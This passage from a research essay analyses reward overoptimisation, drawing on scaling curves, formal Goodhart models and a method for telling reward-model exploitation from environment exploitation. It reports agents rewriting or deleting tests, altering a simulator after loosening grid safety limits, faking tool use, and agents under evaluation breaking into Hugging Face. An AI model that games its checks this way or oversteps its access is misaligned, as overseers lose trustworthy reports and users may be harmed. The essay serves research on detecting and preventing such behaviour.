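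The original WebGPT experiments applied moderate optimisation pressure. The largest best-of-n setting was n = 64, or about 3.2 nats by the usual formula, and the reinforcement learning runs stopped at 7 to 12 nats per episode. Nakano and colleagues remark that the reward model was easy to overoptimise, especially with reinforcement learning. Their paper predates the two formulas, so it contains no estimates of α and β.

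Gao and colleagues published no plot, constants or description of the runs with their footnote, so a reader can't tell whether the policy browsed the web or only wrote answers from references it already had.

Visual similarity would not settle the matter even if the policy did browse. All curves of the form R = d(α − βd) have the same shape. To see this, measure distance as a fraction u of the distance at which the gold score returns to its starting value, so that d = (α/β)u. The formula becomes

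R = (α²/β) · u(1 − u).

The constants now affect only the scales of the two axes, and the same is true of the reinforcement learning formula. If someone plotted each environment in the invented example on axes scaled to fit its data, all four curves would look identical, including the one where β had doubled and the one where it had halved. We would therefore expect "visually similar" results whether the richer environment was safer, equally safe or more dangerous.

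The footnote still suggests that the rise and fall is not limited to InstructGPT's prompts and, if the policy did browse, that it also occurs in tasks with many steps. Either finding would extend premise 1 to a second environment, but comparing the two environments would require the missing constants.

### The limits that Gao, Schulman and Hilton state

The researchers are more cautious about their results than many who cite them. They write that the results are valuable mainly to the extent that they reflect general phenomena, and that it would be "extremely valuable" to confirm whether they generalise to other settings. Both the 2022 and 2023 versions of the paper include this statement, with the WebGPT footnote attached.

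The paper's stated main limitation is the possible gap between the gold labels and what people actually intend. Its example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The trick depended on a physical scene and on what the human judges could see of it, and a text task has no such scene.

The warning about adversarial Goodhart in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bears most directly on the complexity claim. The paper describes it as entirely plausible that later systems could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and suggests that this might cause phase changes that break the trends. A phase change is an abrupt shift in behaviour at some threshold, and a smooth curve fitted below that threshold doesn't show where it is.

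Wang and colleagues describe tampering, so a current agent with a shell might behave worse than the 2022 constants predict. That agent would differ from the models used to fit the constants in both its capabilities and its environment, so we could not tell from the curves which difference was responsible.

### What the curves do support

The curves show that overoptimisation doesn't require a rich environment. A policy that can only write one answer can still optimise a learned score until true quality falls, at levels of optimisation pressure that ordinary training reaches. This is a good reason to expect the same problem wherever a learned reward model supplies the score, and to track quality with an independent measure during training. But the curves don't predict the KL divergence at which true quality will peak in a new environment, so that has to be measured again.

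In the text task, the curves can also be used to predict quantitatively how far to optimise and how much a better reward model will help. It is reasonable to expect a better reward model to help when it scores agents too. This finding is harder to apply when the proxy is a set of programmed tests, which has no parameter count to increase.

The curves could also be part of a longer argument for expecting more damage in rich environments. If α and β stayed roughly constant across environments, and developers applied more pressure in the richer ones, the formulas would predict more overoptimisation there once the policy had passed the peak. Both conditions need separate evidence. Even then, the predicted increase would come from the extra pressure, not from complexity itself.

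Finally, the curves measure average answer quality, in standard deviations of the gold score, whereas the complexity claim is about how often unintended solutions occur and how much harm they do. The average can fall by the same amount whether every answer gets slightly worse or a few become terrible. This difference may not matter much in a text task, but it could matter more than the average does for an agent that can delete a user's files.

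## What theory predicts when the environment grows

The measured curves give α and β for a single environment, so any expectation about richer ones has to come from theory. Several formal models of proxy optimisation contain a quantity that changes with the environment. This quantity differs from model to model, so the models give different predictions about whether overoptimisation should do more damage in a richer environment. An experiment could show some of them to be wrong.

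### The number of states and actions

The simplest way to make an environment richer is to make it larger. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies this case using Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical description of an environment. An MDP lists the possible states, the actions, and the probability that taking an action in one state leads to any given next state. It also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much the agent values later rewards.

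Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a flat-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction through it. With |S| states and |A| actions, the solid has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Two states and two actions give a polygon, and 64 states and 16 actions give a solid with 960 dimensions.

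Optimising a proxy moves the policy through the solid in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, true reward also rises until the policy reaches a wall. The policy then slides along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which can lower true reward. For example, if the proxy points 30° away from the wall's perpendicular, a true reward 40° from the proxy can lie on the other side of the perpendicular, in which case it falls as the policy slides. A true reward 20° from the proxy keeps rising.

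Each state-action pair adds a potential wall, because no policy can take an action less than zero times. A larger environment therefore has more walls, and Karwowski and colleagues point out that every change of direction at a wall brings a new risk of decline. Their own experiments don't support the complexity claim, even though this reasoning seems to.

They first tested 30,400 combinations of environment and proxy, in grids, trees and randomly generated MDPs. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of them. They then varied one property of random MDPs at a time. For each run they measured how far true reward fell from its peak by the end of optimisation, as a share of the gap between the worst and best achievable true reward.

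| Property varied | Correlation with the size of the fall |
|---|---|
| Number of states | −0.01 (not statistically significant) |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Discount factor γ | +0.07 |
| Angle between proxy and true reward | +0.29 |

The number of states made no detectable difference, even in a repeat test with larger state counts. Falls were slightly smaller in environments with more actions. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the average fall from about 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the achievable range. A higher γ makes the agent plan further ahead, so this is weak evidence that overoptimisation is somewhat worse in long tasks. The proxy's accuracy mattered far more than any of these factors. Proxies further from the true reward produced larger falls and earlier peaks.

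In this model, size alone does no harm, and richness would matter mainly if it made the proxy less accurate. The experiments couldn't show whether it does, because each proxy blended the true reward with a second, randomly drawn reward. This scatters the proxy's errors across the states, so a new state adds one more random error. A new tool in a shell might instead let the agent overwrite the tests used to reward it.

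The measurements also don't capture differences in how harmful the environments' outcomes are, because the researchers rescaled true reward in every environment to run from 0 to 1. An environment whose worst outcome was a hundred times worse would produce the same figures.

### How much of the environment the scorer's data covers

Aouad and colleagues provide a way to connect the environment to the accuracy of the proxy. Their model contains n possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The policy learns the results of M comparisons between responses, then chooses a relevant response while keeping its average KL divergence from the starting policy within K nats. They prove that its average gain in true reward is at most

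σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

This bound doesn't depend on n, the number of possible responses, so adding responses that nobody has compared doesn't change it, provided p stays the same. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy's best option is to choose among these. The √(2 ln N) approximation for the best of N draws from a bell curve then gives the second term in the bound.

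The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. Once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, so we call this value the useful budget. As an example, we use σ = 1 and M = 300,000, the size of the researchers' largest dataset.

| Share of responses relevant to a prompt, p | Useful budget | Highest possible gain | Best-of-n that uses the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 standard deviations | n ≈ 16,000 |
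| 0.0001 | 4.1 nats | 2.9 standard deviations | n ≈ 165 |

Because only the product of p and M matters, the designer could restore the original budget by collecting 30 million comparisons, a hundred times as many as before.

Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts, and say that it isn't central to their analysis. They don't interpret a low p as a sign of a rich environment, but that interpretation is plausible for some kinds of richness. If a new tool creates options that matter for only a few tasks, the total number of options grows while most tasks have as many relevant ones as before, so p falls. If the tool instead increases the number of relevant options for every task in proportion to the total, p and the bound stay the same.

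In the model, true reward also levels off past the useful budget rather than declining. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so on average it doesn't overestimate true reward. For true reward to fall, the proxy would have to give high scores to bad responses, as the reward models in the 2022 experiment did. A lower p therefore predicts an earlier plateau, and it predicts an earlier peak only if we add a proxy of that kind.

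For real agents, the hardest assumption to accept is that one response's quality carries no information about another's. Reward models do generalise, and the paper's experiments depended on this because they tested proxies on prompts absent from the training data. Those experiments varied M but not p, so the drop from 8.7 to 4.1 nats has only been calculated.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) predicts that as an agent receives more tools, the share of quality that evaluation covers falls towards zero and the severity of reward hacking grows without limit. The argument builds on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers with several duties shift their effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy. For an AI agent, every new tool adds aspects of quality to check. The paper assumes that the number of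 these aspects grows combinatorially with the number of tools, while evaluation effort grows at most linearly.

Suppose every pair of tools creates one aspect of quality and the designer writes five checks per tool. Ten tools then have 50 checks for 45 pairs, but a hundred tools have only 500 checks for 4,950 pairs, so about nine in ten pairs go unchecked.

The assumption of combinatorial growth is close to being the complexity claim, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. Many pairs of tools never interact in a way that affects the result, and one check on the final state, such as whether a repaired program still runs, can cover many interactions at once. If the aspects of quality grew only in proportion to the number of tools, coverage would stay constant and the prediction would no longer follow.

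### Rare outcomes with enormous scores

Coverage describes how often the scorer is likely to be wrong, but the size of its largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can determine whether a limit on KL divergence offers any protection. The paper treats proxy reward as true reward plus an error. The error is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed otherwise.

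Suppose that, under the starting policy, the error exceeds any large value x with probability x⁻³, which is a heavy tail. An error above 1,000 then has a one-in-a-billion chance. A new policy that raises this chance to 1 percent, and otherwise behaves as before, increases average proxy reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produced errors above a million once in 100,000 episodes would increase average proxy reward by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, so that the chance of exceeding x was e⁻ˣ, each change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

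Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. If proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an average proxy reward as high as we like with a KL divergence from the starting policy as close to zero as we like. If true reward is light-tailed, such a small change in the policy can hardly affect it. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means only that true reward ends up no higher than it started.

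Kwa and colleagues also generalise the earlier point that independent noise can't make quality fall. If such noise follows something like a bell curve and true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. They think the gold scores in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment probably fell because the error was not independent of quality. The features that fooled the reward model may also have made the answers worse.

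*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. The scores of randomly sampled text looked mostly light-tailed. The paper also reports a search for token sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best of these 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search could not cover every possible sequence, so it doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

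The environment affects this model through the distribution of proxy reward over whole episodes. Whether longer episodes make the tail heavier can depend on how the score accumulates. If each step adds an independent, light-tailed amount, the total is still light-tailed. If each step multiplies the score by a random factor, as happens with an investment, the total tends towards a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. A richer environment could also contain a single rare event with an enormous score, such as a bug that makes a points counter increase uncontrollably.

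Many agents receive a score with a maximum, such as the share of tests that pass. Such a score can't have a heavy tail, which limits where this argument applies. An agent that deletes the tests may get full marks, but no more. Bounding a score has a drawback when the goal itself has no natural limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would no longer have an incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

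The proof for sequential tasks also assumes that the agent's actions fully determine what happens, as they do in text generation. The theorem therefore applies only if the extreme scores are within the agent's control. A trader's returns may be heavy-tailed because markets are, but no trading policy can make the luckiest trajectories more frequent at will. The theorem likewise doesn't apply to a richer environment that adds only random noise, even if the noise makes the tail much heavier.

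Bounding the score doesn't remove the other danger, which is that error can depend on quality. When the agent deletes the tests, for example, the error is as large as it can be and the true reward is low. If a new tool makes many such episodes possible, light tails provide little protection.

Finally, the theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect the result to depend on the training dynamics. A policy has to encounter a one-in-a-billion event before it can learn to aim at it.

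### Outcomes that the designer can't foresee

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most direct theoretical case for the complexity claim. Its model, which Aouad and colleagues cite for their worry about long-running agents, is the only one of these models in which optimisation leaves the world worse off than doing nothing.

The designer writes a proxy reward before the agent learns anything about its environment, and never revises it. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

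Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold that lies between two baselines. The first baseline is the result of an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, will fall over and lie there. It is useless but safe because it lacks the competence to do serious damage. The second baseline is the result of maximising an uninformed reward function, which is an arbitrary goal such as the output of an untrained network that converts camera images into scores. A superintelligent robot that maximised this output would rearrange the world to produce strange images, and the result would probably be disastrous.

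The paper illustrates the danger with a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages occur when sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. A random agent would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

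Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the designer's true preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here, a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. D is a KL divergence that compares the safety threshold with the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

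A simplified version shows where the two factors come from. Suppose the possible outcomes are sorted into a million bins, and the real environment will make only one bin reachable. The agent will choose the outcome in that bin with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which bin it will be, the top-rated outcome has to be safe in a large enough share of the bins. Each bin requires D bits of information, so the total is a million times D.

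True reward in this model runs from −1 to 1. If the threshold is 0.5 and the corresponding figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With a million bins, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need over 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. Collecting them would be expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive totals by supposing that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. How much information the theorem requires in practice depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured for a real agent.

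The environment's effect here depends on how uncertain the designer is about what will be possible, not on the environment's size. If the agent could always bring about one particular outcome, *a* would equal 1 and the first factor would have no effect, even in a vast environment. A small environment could be more demanding if the designer had no idea which outcomes the agent could reach.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes, as Aouad and colleagues' model does, that outcomes have independent true rewards, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which all the outcomes in a group share the same reward. The designer then needs information about groups, and the bound depends on the chance that the agent can reach a group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes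 are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance of reaching the group is about one in a thousand, and the information required falls a thousandfold. How much generalisation helps therefore depends on how strongly attainability is correlated within groups.

The theorem also describes an agent that optimises completely, whereas the complexity claim compares environments at equal, limited pressure. Marklund and colleagues address limited pressure in a separate result, Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of pressure let the agent do better than any uninformed policy. Together, the two results give a rise followed by a fall, as in the measured curves. They don't show whether the peak comes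 earlier in a more complex environment.

The model does not cover two common practices. Developers often update a proxy as they watch an agent work, which lets them add information about the outcomes that turn out to be reachable. They also usually stop training early and deploy the agent with fixed parameters, so it no longer explicitly optimises anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such agents are safe.

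### Rival predictions

Suppose researchers optimise an agent against a proxy with equal pressure in a simple environment and a richer one, and track true reward in both. The models suggest four results.

- **An earlier peak.** True reward stops rising at a lower optimisation pressure in the richer environment. Aouad and colleagues' bound points this way if richness lowers p, and so do Karwowski and colleagues' experiments if it widens the angle between proxy and true reward. A peak at the same or higher pressure would count against this prediction.
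- **A steeper fall.** Past the peak, the same additional pressure does more damage in the richer environment. This would fit the small effect of γ that Karwowski and colleagues found, as well as the claim that evaluation coverage shrinks as tools multiply. Falls of equal steepness would count against it.
- **A sudden new kind of failure.** Over a small increase in pressure, proxy reward jumps while true reward stalls or collapses, because the agent has found an exploit that the simple environment lacks. Heavy-tailed errors could cause this, and so could an unforeseen outcome like the altered simulator. Experimenters have seen abrupt shifts of this kind, but a smooth curve would rule them out only for the range of pressure tested.
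- **No change once scorer coverage is equal.** The richer environment does worse at first, but the difference disappears when the designer collects enough comparisons or writes enough tests to make the proxy equally accurate in both. The absence of n from Aouad and colleagues' bound suggests this, as does the negligible effect of the number of states in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. If a gap remained, the environment would have to matter in some way other than through coverage.

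## Telling reward-model exploitation from environment exploitation

Some of these predictions concern mistakes by the reward model, and others concern flaws in the environment. To test them, an experimenter has to work out which produced an undeserved score.

### From action to score

An agent's actions change its environment, the change leaves evidence, and a scorer turns that evidence into a number. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program edits the code, which changes how the program behaves. A test run then produces a log, and the scorer reads the log and the agent's summary and gives a mark.

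In reward-model exploitation, the evidence accurately shows what happened, but the scorer misjudges it. For example, the log might list three failed tests, but the scorer gives a high mark because the agent's summary sounds confident. We use the term for mistakes by human judges and programmed checks as well as by learned reward models. In environment exploitation, the agent produces high-scoring evidence in a way the designer did not intend, such as by deleting the failing tests, and the scorer may read the resulting log correctly.

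*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction between two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by changing its source code, or with the information the function receives about the world. Both count as environment exploitation here, as do tricks that leave the function and its input alone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelters, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The seekers did find the hiders, and the scorer recorded this correctly.

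*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the distinction mathematically. It starts from Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders in the same world. In model exploitation, the reward function stays the same, but the order of the two policies reverses between two descriptions of how the world responds to actions.

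The paper is about agents that plan or train in an inaccurate simulator, but we can apply its definition to a designer's false beliefs. Suppose the score is the share of tests passed, and an honest repair passes 90 percent. A designer who assumes that the test files can't change expects that an agent that tries to edit them will score zero. On the real machine the edit works and scores 100 percent, so the ranking of the two strategies reverses.

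### Why a single-turn text task has only one of the mechanisms

In a single-turn text task, the response is the action, the outcome and the evidence. The evidence can't misrepresent the outcome because they are the same text, so any undeserved score must come from an error in the scorer.

The mathematics in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leads to the same conclusion. When only the immediate reward counts, the value of a policy π is

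J(π) = Σₛ d₀(s) Σₐ π(a|s) R(s, a),

where d₀(s) is the probability of starting with prompt s, π(a|s) is the probability of giving answer a to that prompt, and R(s, a) is the reward. The formula has no term for how the world responds, so every description of the world's responses ranks the policies identically. Model exploitation is then impossible, but reward hacking is not.

The α and β in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves describe what happens when a policy exploits a scorer. Even if both constants carried over unchanged to an agent with shell access, they would leave out any damage from environment exploitation.

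The text task as the researchers defined it leaves no room for environment exploitation, but the computer that runs it might. If an answer crashed the scoring program and received full marks as a result, that would be environment exploitation. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might be able to use it to set its own score. Asking a language-model judge for full marks in an answer is reward-model exploitation, because the judge receives exactly what the policy wrote and misjudges it.

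### Hard cases

For agents that act over many steps, a useful test is to imagine a careful judge who knows the intended goal and receives the same evidence as the scorer. If the judge would give a lower mark, the scorer marked the evidence wrongly. If the judge would give the same undeserved mark, the problem is how the agent produced the evidence.

Suppose an agent edits a unit test, a small program that checks one part of a larger one. The test is both a file in the agent's environment and part of the scorer, so the edit might seem to be either environment exploitation or reward-model exploitation. We can tell which it is by running the original tests on the agent's final program, on a machine the agent can't reach. If they fail, the score depended on the edit, and the agent exploited the environment.

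The agent's program might instead pass the original tests by recognising the test inputs and printing stored answers. This is reward-model exploitation, because the tests received the whole program and a person reading it would notice the trick. If the agent copied the answers from a file it was never meant to open, it exploited the environment as well.

Gao and colleagues illustrated the gap between labels and intentions with a robot that only appears to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of the robot's behaviour, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flawed reward, whereas Wang and colleagues list "camera-angle hacks" under exploitation of the environment.

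The right label depends on what the clips showed. If a careful viewer could have noticed the gap between hand and object, perhaps from a shadow, the judges misread the clips and this was reward-model exploitation. If the camera angle hid the gap completely, better judges would have made no difference, and it was environment exploitation. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. Environment exploitation seems the better label because this fix changed the evidence rather than the judges, but its success doesn't prove that, since the lines would also have helped careless judges.

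In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call it tool-call hacking when an agent calls a search tool without relying on what it returns. Such agents typically receive one reward for correctly formatted tool calls and another for a correct final answer, so they can earn both by running a search, ignoring the results and answering from memory. Ma and colleagues expect this problem mainly with search tools, because the output of a calculator or a piece of code usually goes straight into the answer and its failures are visible.

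The agent has altered nothing, and the transcript truthfully records a search followed by an answer. Nothing has gone wrong if the designer wants only correct answers, but if the designer wants answers based on sources, this is reward-model exploitation, because the scorer has rewarded an answer that wasn't based on the search. A careful judge could easily miss this too, because the transcript doesn't show whether a different search result would have changed the answer.

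Ma and colleagues replaced the text of search results with the single word "content". The agent, DeepResearcher, often carried on as if it had found the information it needed. They give one reasoning step as a typical example but don't report how often this happened.

Ma and colleagues also trained a version of DeepResearcher with one more tool. Web search came to account for 94.6 percent of its tool calls, while the tool for reading web pages fell to 3.2 percent. According to a language-model judge, this version gave fewer correct answers than the original on five of seven question sets. Ma and colleagues interpret the collapse as severe tool-call hacking. Another possible explanation is that the larger choice of tools made good research strategies harder to learn, which would lower accuracy without any exploit.

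The points counter in the boat-racing game CoastRunners correctly recorded every target the boat hit, but points were a poor measure of racing. Someone who watched the boat go in circles would give it a low mark for racing, which suggests reward-model exploitation, but someone who saw only the final total would not object. The classification therefore depends on how much of the episode counts as evidence, and an experimenter should decide this before looking at the results.

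The circling was also an unintended route through the game. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent probably wouldn't have learned it if the course had lacked a lagoon or had its targets in slightly different places. The exploit depended on both a poorly chosen score and the layout of the course.

### Where the line blurs

Dharna and colleagues divide many of their anecdotes into flawed rewards and weak environments, but they sometimes choose the category by how the researchers fixed the problem. In one anecdote, agents learning to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II discovered that if they left the area where the training software controlled them, the game's own competent AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environmental weakness. They say they would have called it reward hacking if the researchers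 had penalised the agents for leaving. The agents' behaviour was the same whichever fix the researchers chose, so the fix is a poor guide to the cause.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* helps explain why such cases are hard to classify. It proves that any instance of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. If two descriptions of the world rank two policies in opposite orders, there is a second reward function that produces the same disagreement within a single world.

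The reverse isn't true. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing button A and another rewards pressing button B, regardless of what happens next. No change to how the world responds could reproduce that difference. Someone can therefore always describe an environment exploit as a fault in the reward. The description may be formally correct, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to collect more comparisons or lock the test files.

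Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey sorts reward hacking into four levels by what the policy exploits. The last column below shows the results of applying the careful-judge test to their examples.

| Level in the survey | Examples | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Padding, flattery | Reward-model exploitation |
| Representation | Invented reasoning that ends in a correct answer | Reward-model exploitation if honest reasoning is part of the goal |
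| Evaluator | Text that targets a language-model judge's weaknesses | Reward-model exploitation |
| Environment | Rewritten tests, suppressed error logs, camera-angle tricks | Mostly environment exploitation |

The first three levels can all occur in a single-turn text task. The survey also assigns stored test answers to the environment level, but the careful-judge test attributes them to the scorer unless the agent obtained them improperly.

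Environment exploitation requires an available route, and some routes take little capability to find. GenProg, the evolutionary program-repair system, deleted its answer files without any understanding of how the scoring worked. A very capable policy that can only write one answer has no test files to delete. This is a larger disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who present the levels as an escalation that follows from growing capability and optimisation pressure, with the environment level as "the absolute limit".

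*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, gives an unordered list that separates exploitation of learned rewards, exploitation of visible tests, manipulation of the environment where code runs, and neglect of unmeasured qualities. The list is easier to use in an experiment because each item suggests a different fix.

The available routes can also extend beyond the environment the designers had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

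### A diagnostic procedure

An experimenter can separate the mechanisms in four steps.

1. Save every trajectory, along with the exact evidence that the scorer received.
2. Give the same evidence to an independent judge who knows the intended goal. The policy stays fixed, so any difference in marks comes from the scoring.
3. Audit what actually happened, for example by running hidden tests on the final program and checking which files changed. This gives an estimate of true reward.
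4. Repair the suspected flaw in the environment, then train again from the same starting policy at the same optimisation pressure.

*EvalSafetyGap* supports the last step. It recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed, as well as the number of independent runs and what counted as an exploit.

Suppose a scorer passes 90 out of 100 attempted program repairs. The independent judge passes 75 of those 90, and the audit finds that 40 of the 75 are honest solutions. If P, J and T are the numbers passed by the scorer, the judge and the audit, then

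P − T = (P − J) + (J − T)
50 = 15 + 35.

The scorer misjudged 15 episodes, and in the other 35 the agent produced evidence that would mislead even a careful reader. The two counts always sum to 50, but the split is only as accurate as the judge. If the judge shared the scorer's mistake in 5 of the 15 episodes, it would pass 80 episodes and the split would become 10 and 40, with the 5 shared mistakes wrongly counted as environment exploitation. A judge from the same model family as the scorer is risky because it may share the scorer's mistakes.

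Fixing the environment is a way to check the diagnosis. Suppose the 35 episodes involved edited tests, so the experimenter makes the test files read-only and trains again. The scorer now passes 85 repairs, and the judge and the audit both pass the same 60. The environment's part of the gap has disappeared, which confirms the diagnosis. However, the scorer's part has grown from 15 to 25, because the policy can no longer edit tests and has learned to write more misleading summaries. The total gap has therefore fallen by 25 rather than the 35 expected from the original split.

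In this example the two flaws interact. Measuring the interaction requires four training runs: one with both flaws, one with only the first repaired, one with only the second repaired, and one with both repaired. The interaction is the gap with both flaws, minus the gaps from the two single-repair runs, plus the gap with both repaired. The table shows invented gaps for four cases. The second row continues the example, on the assumption that repairing only the scorer would leave a gap of 35.

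| Case | No repairs | Scorer repaired | Environment repaired | Both repaired | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate exploits | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial substitution | 50 | 35 | 25 | 0 | −10 |
| Every exploit needs both flaws | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +50 |
| Either flaw is enough | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −50 |

Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that probably belongs in the third row. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady electrical wave. The result was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The signal was unsteady, but it looked stable in the two milliseconds that the scoring program sampled. A longer sample would probably have exposed the circuit, and a room shielded from radio waves would have left it with nothing to amplify.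 Either change alone could therefore appear to account for the whole gap.

If either flaw alone allows exploitation, the experimenter can make the opposite error. Locking the test files doesn't stop the exploitation, because the policy switches to fooling the scorer. An experimenter who tried only that repair would wrongly conclude that the environment didn't matter.

An agent's written reasoning can suggest which flaw to repair first. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), two language models rated the reasoning that accompanied attempts at coding tasks, looking for predictions about what the evaluator would accept and for workable ways to exploit it. These ratings cover only what the agent writes down, so a lack of such reasoning doesn't rule out an exploit.

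### Whether the mechanisms scale alike

A better scorer should reduce reward-model exploitation much more than environment exploitation. In the text task, larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. They may not help with a flaw in the environment, because the scorer may already be interpreting the evidence correctly. If an edited test suite produces a log in which every test passes, a larger reward model will receive the same log and give the same score. In the example with 90 passes, halving the scorer's errors would remove seven or eight of the 15 misjudged episodes and none of the other 35.

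The mechanisms may also respond differently to optimisation pressure. Padding an answer with an extra sentence might raise its score slightly, so training can increase padding gradually. An edit to a test file, however, either works or doesn't. Suppose the starting policy makes a working edit in one episode out of 10,000. A training run of 1,000 episodes has about a 10 percent chance of including one, while a run of 100,000 would almost certainly include one. Once the edit has earned full marks, reinforcement learning can quickly make it common. The gap would therefore stay small for a long time and then rise abruptly.

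Scorers can also fail abruptly. A phrase that makes a language-model judge award full marks earns full reward, just as editing a test does, and a policy might find it just as suddenly. The size and rarity of an exploit determine how abruptly it appears, whether it lies in the scorer or the environment. Reward-model exploitation may typically be gradual and environment exploitation sudden, but the definitions don't require this.

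Reward models that do better on validation tasks are not always more robust to optimisation. Wang and colleagues describe research on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models beat answer-only versions on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers optimised policies against them.

The most serious objection is that a scorer can catch environment exploits if it receives more evidence. A scorer that receives a record of changed files, for example, can penalise an edited test even if the environment still allows the edit. An exploit therefore earns full reward only if the scorer lacks evidence of it or doesn't use that evidence. Ma and colleagues did something similar for tool-call hacking. They rewarded their agent for citing specific search results, and for changing its judgement of whether the evidence was helpful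 when they altered that evidence. The agent's accuracy on two sets of questions was 67.2 and 78.0 percent, compared with 61.7 and 67.4 percent for the version of DeepResearcher with the extra tool. The new rewards may not explain the whole difference, because they had first fine-tuned their agent on examples written by GPT-5.

Environment flaws also have an advantage for the designer, because a repair can remove them completely, whereas learned reward models usually improve by degrees. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the original playground had no boundary, so hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. Adding boundaries ended this strategy, but the hiders later learned to push ramps out through the new walls, where the seekers couldn't use them. Whether repairs reduce environment exploitation overall depends on how many other exploits remain and how easily the policy can find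 them.

Policy size may also affect the two kinds of exploitation differently. Gao and colleagues' larger policy exploited its reward model about as much as their smaller one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports a threshold in one coding environment, where visible reward hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a measurable ability to model the evaluator. This is some evidence that larger policies become more dangerous when they work on code, but the two studies differ in models, scorers and training as well as environments. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer any general effect of scale from differences in reward-hacking rates between models.

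## Measuring optimisation pressure in multi-step tasks

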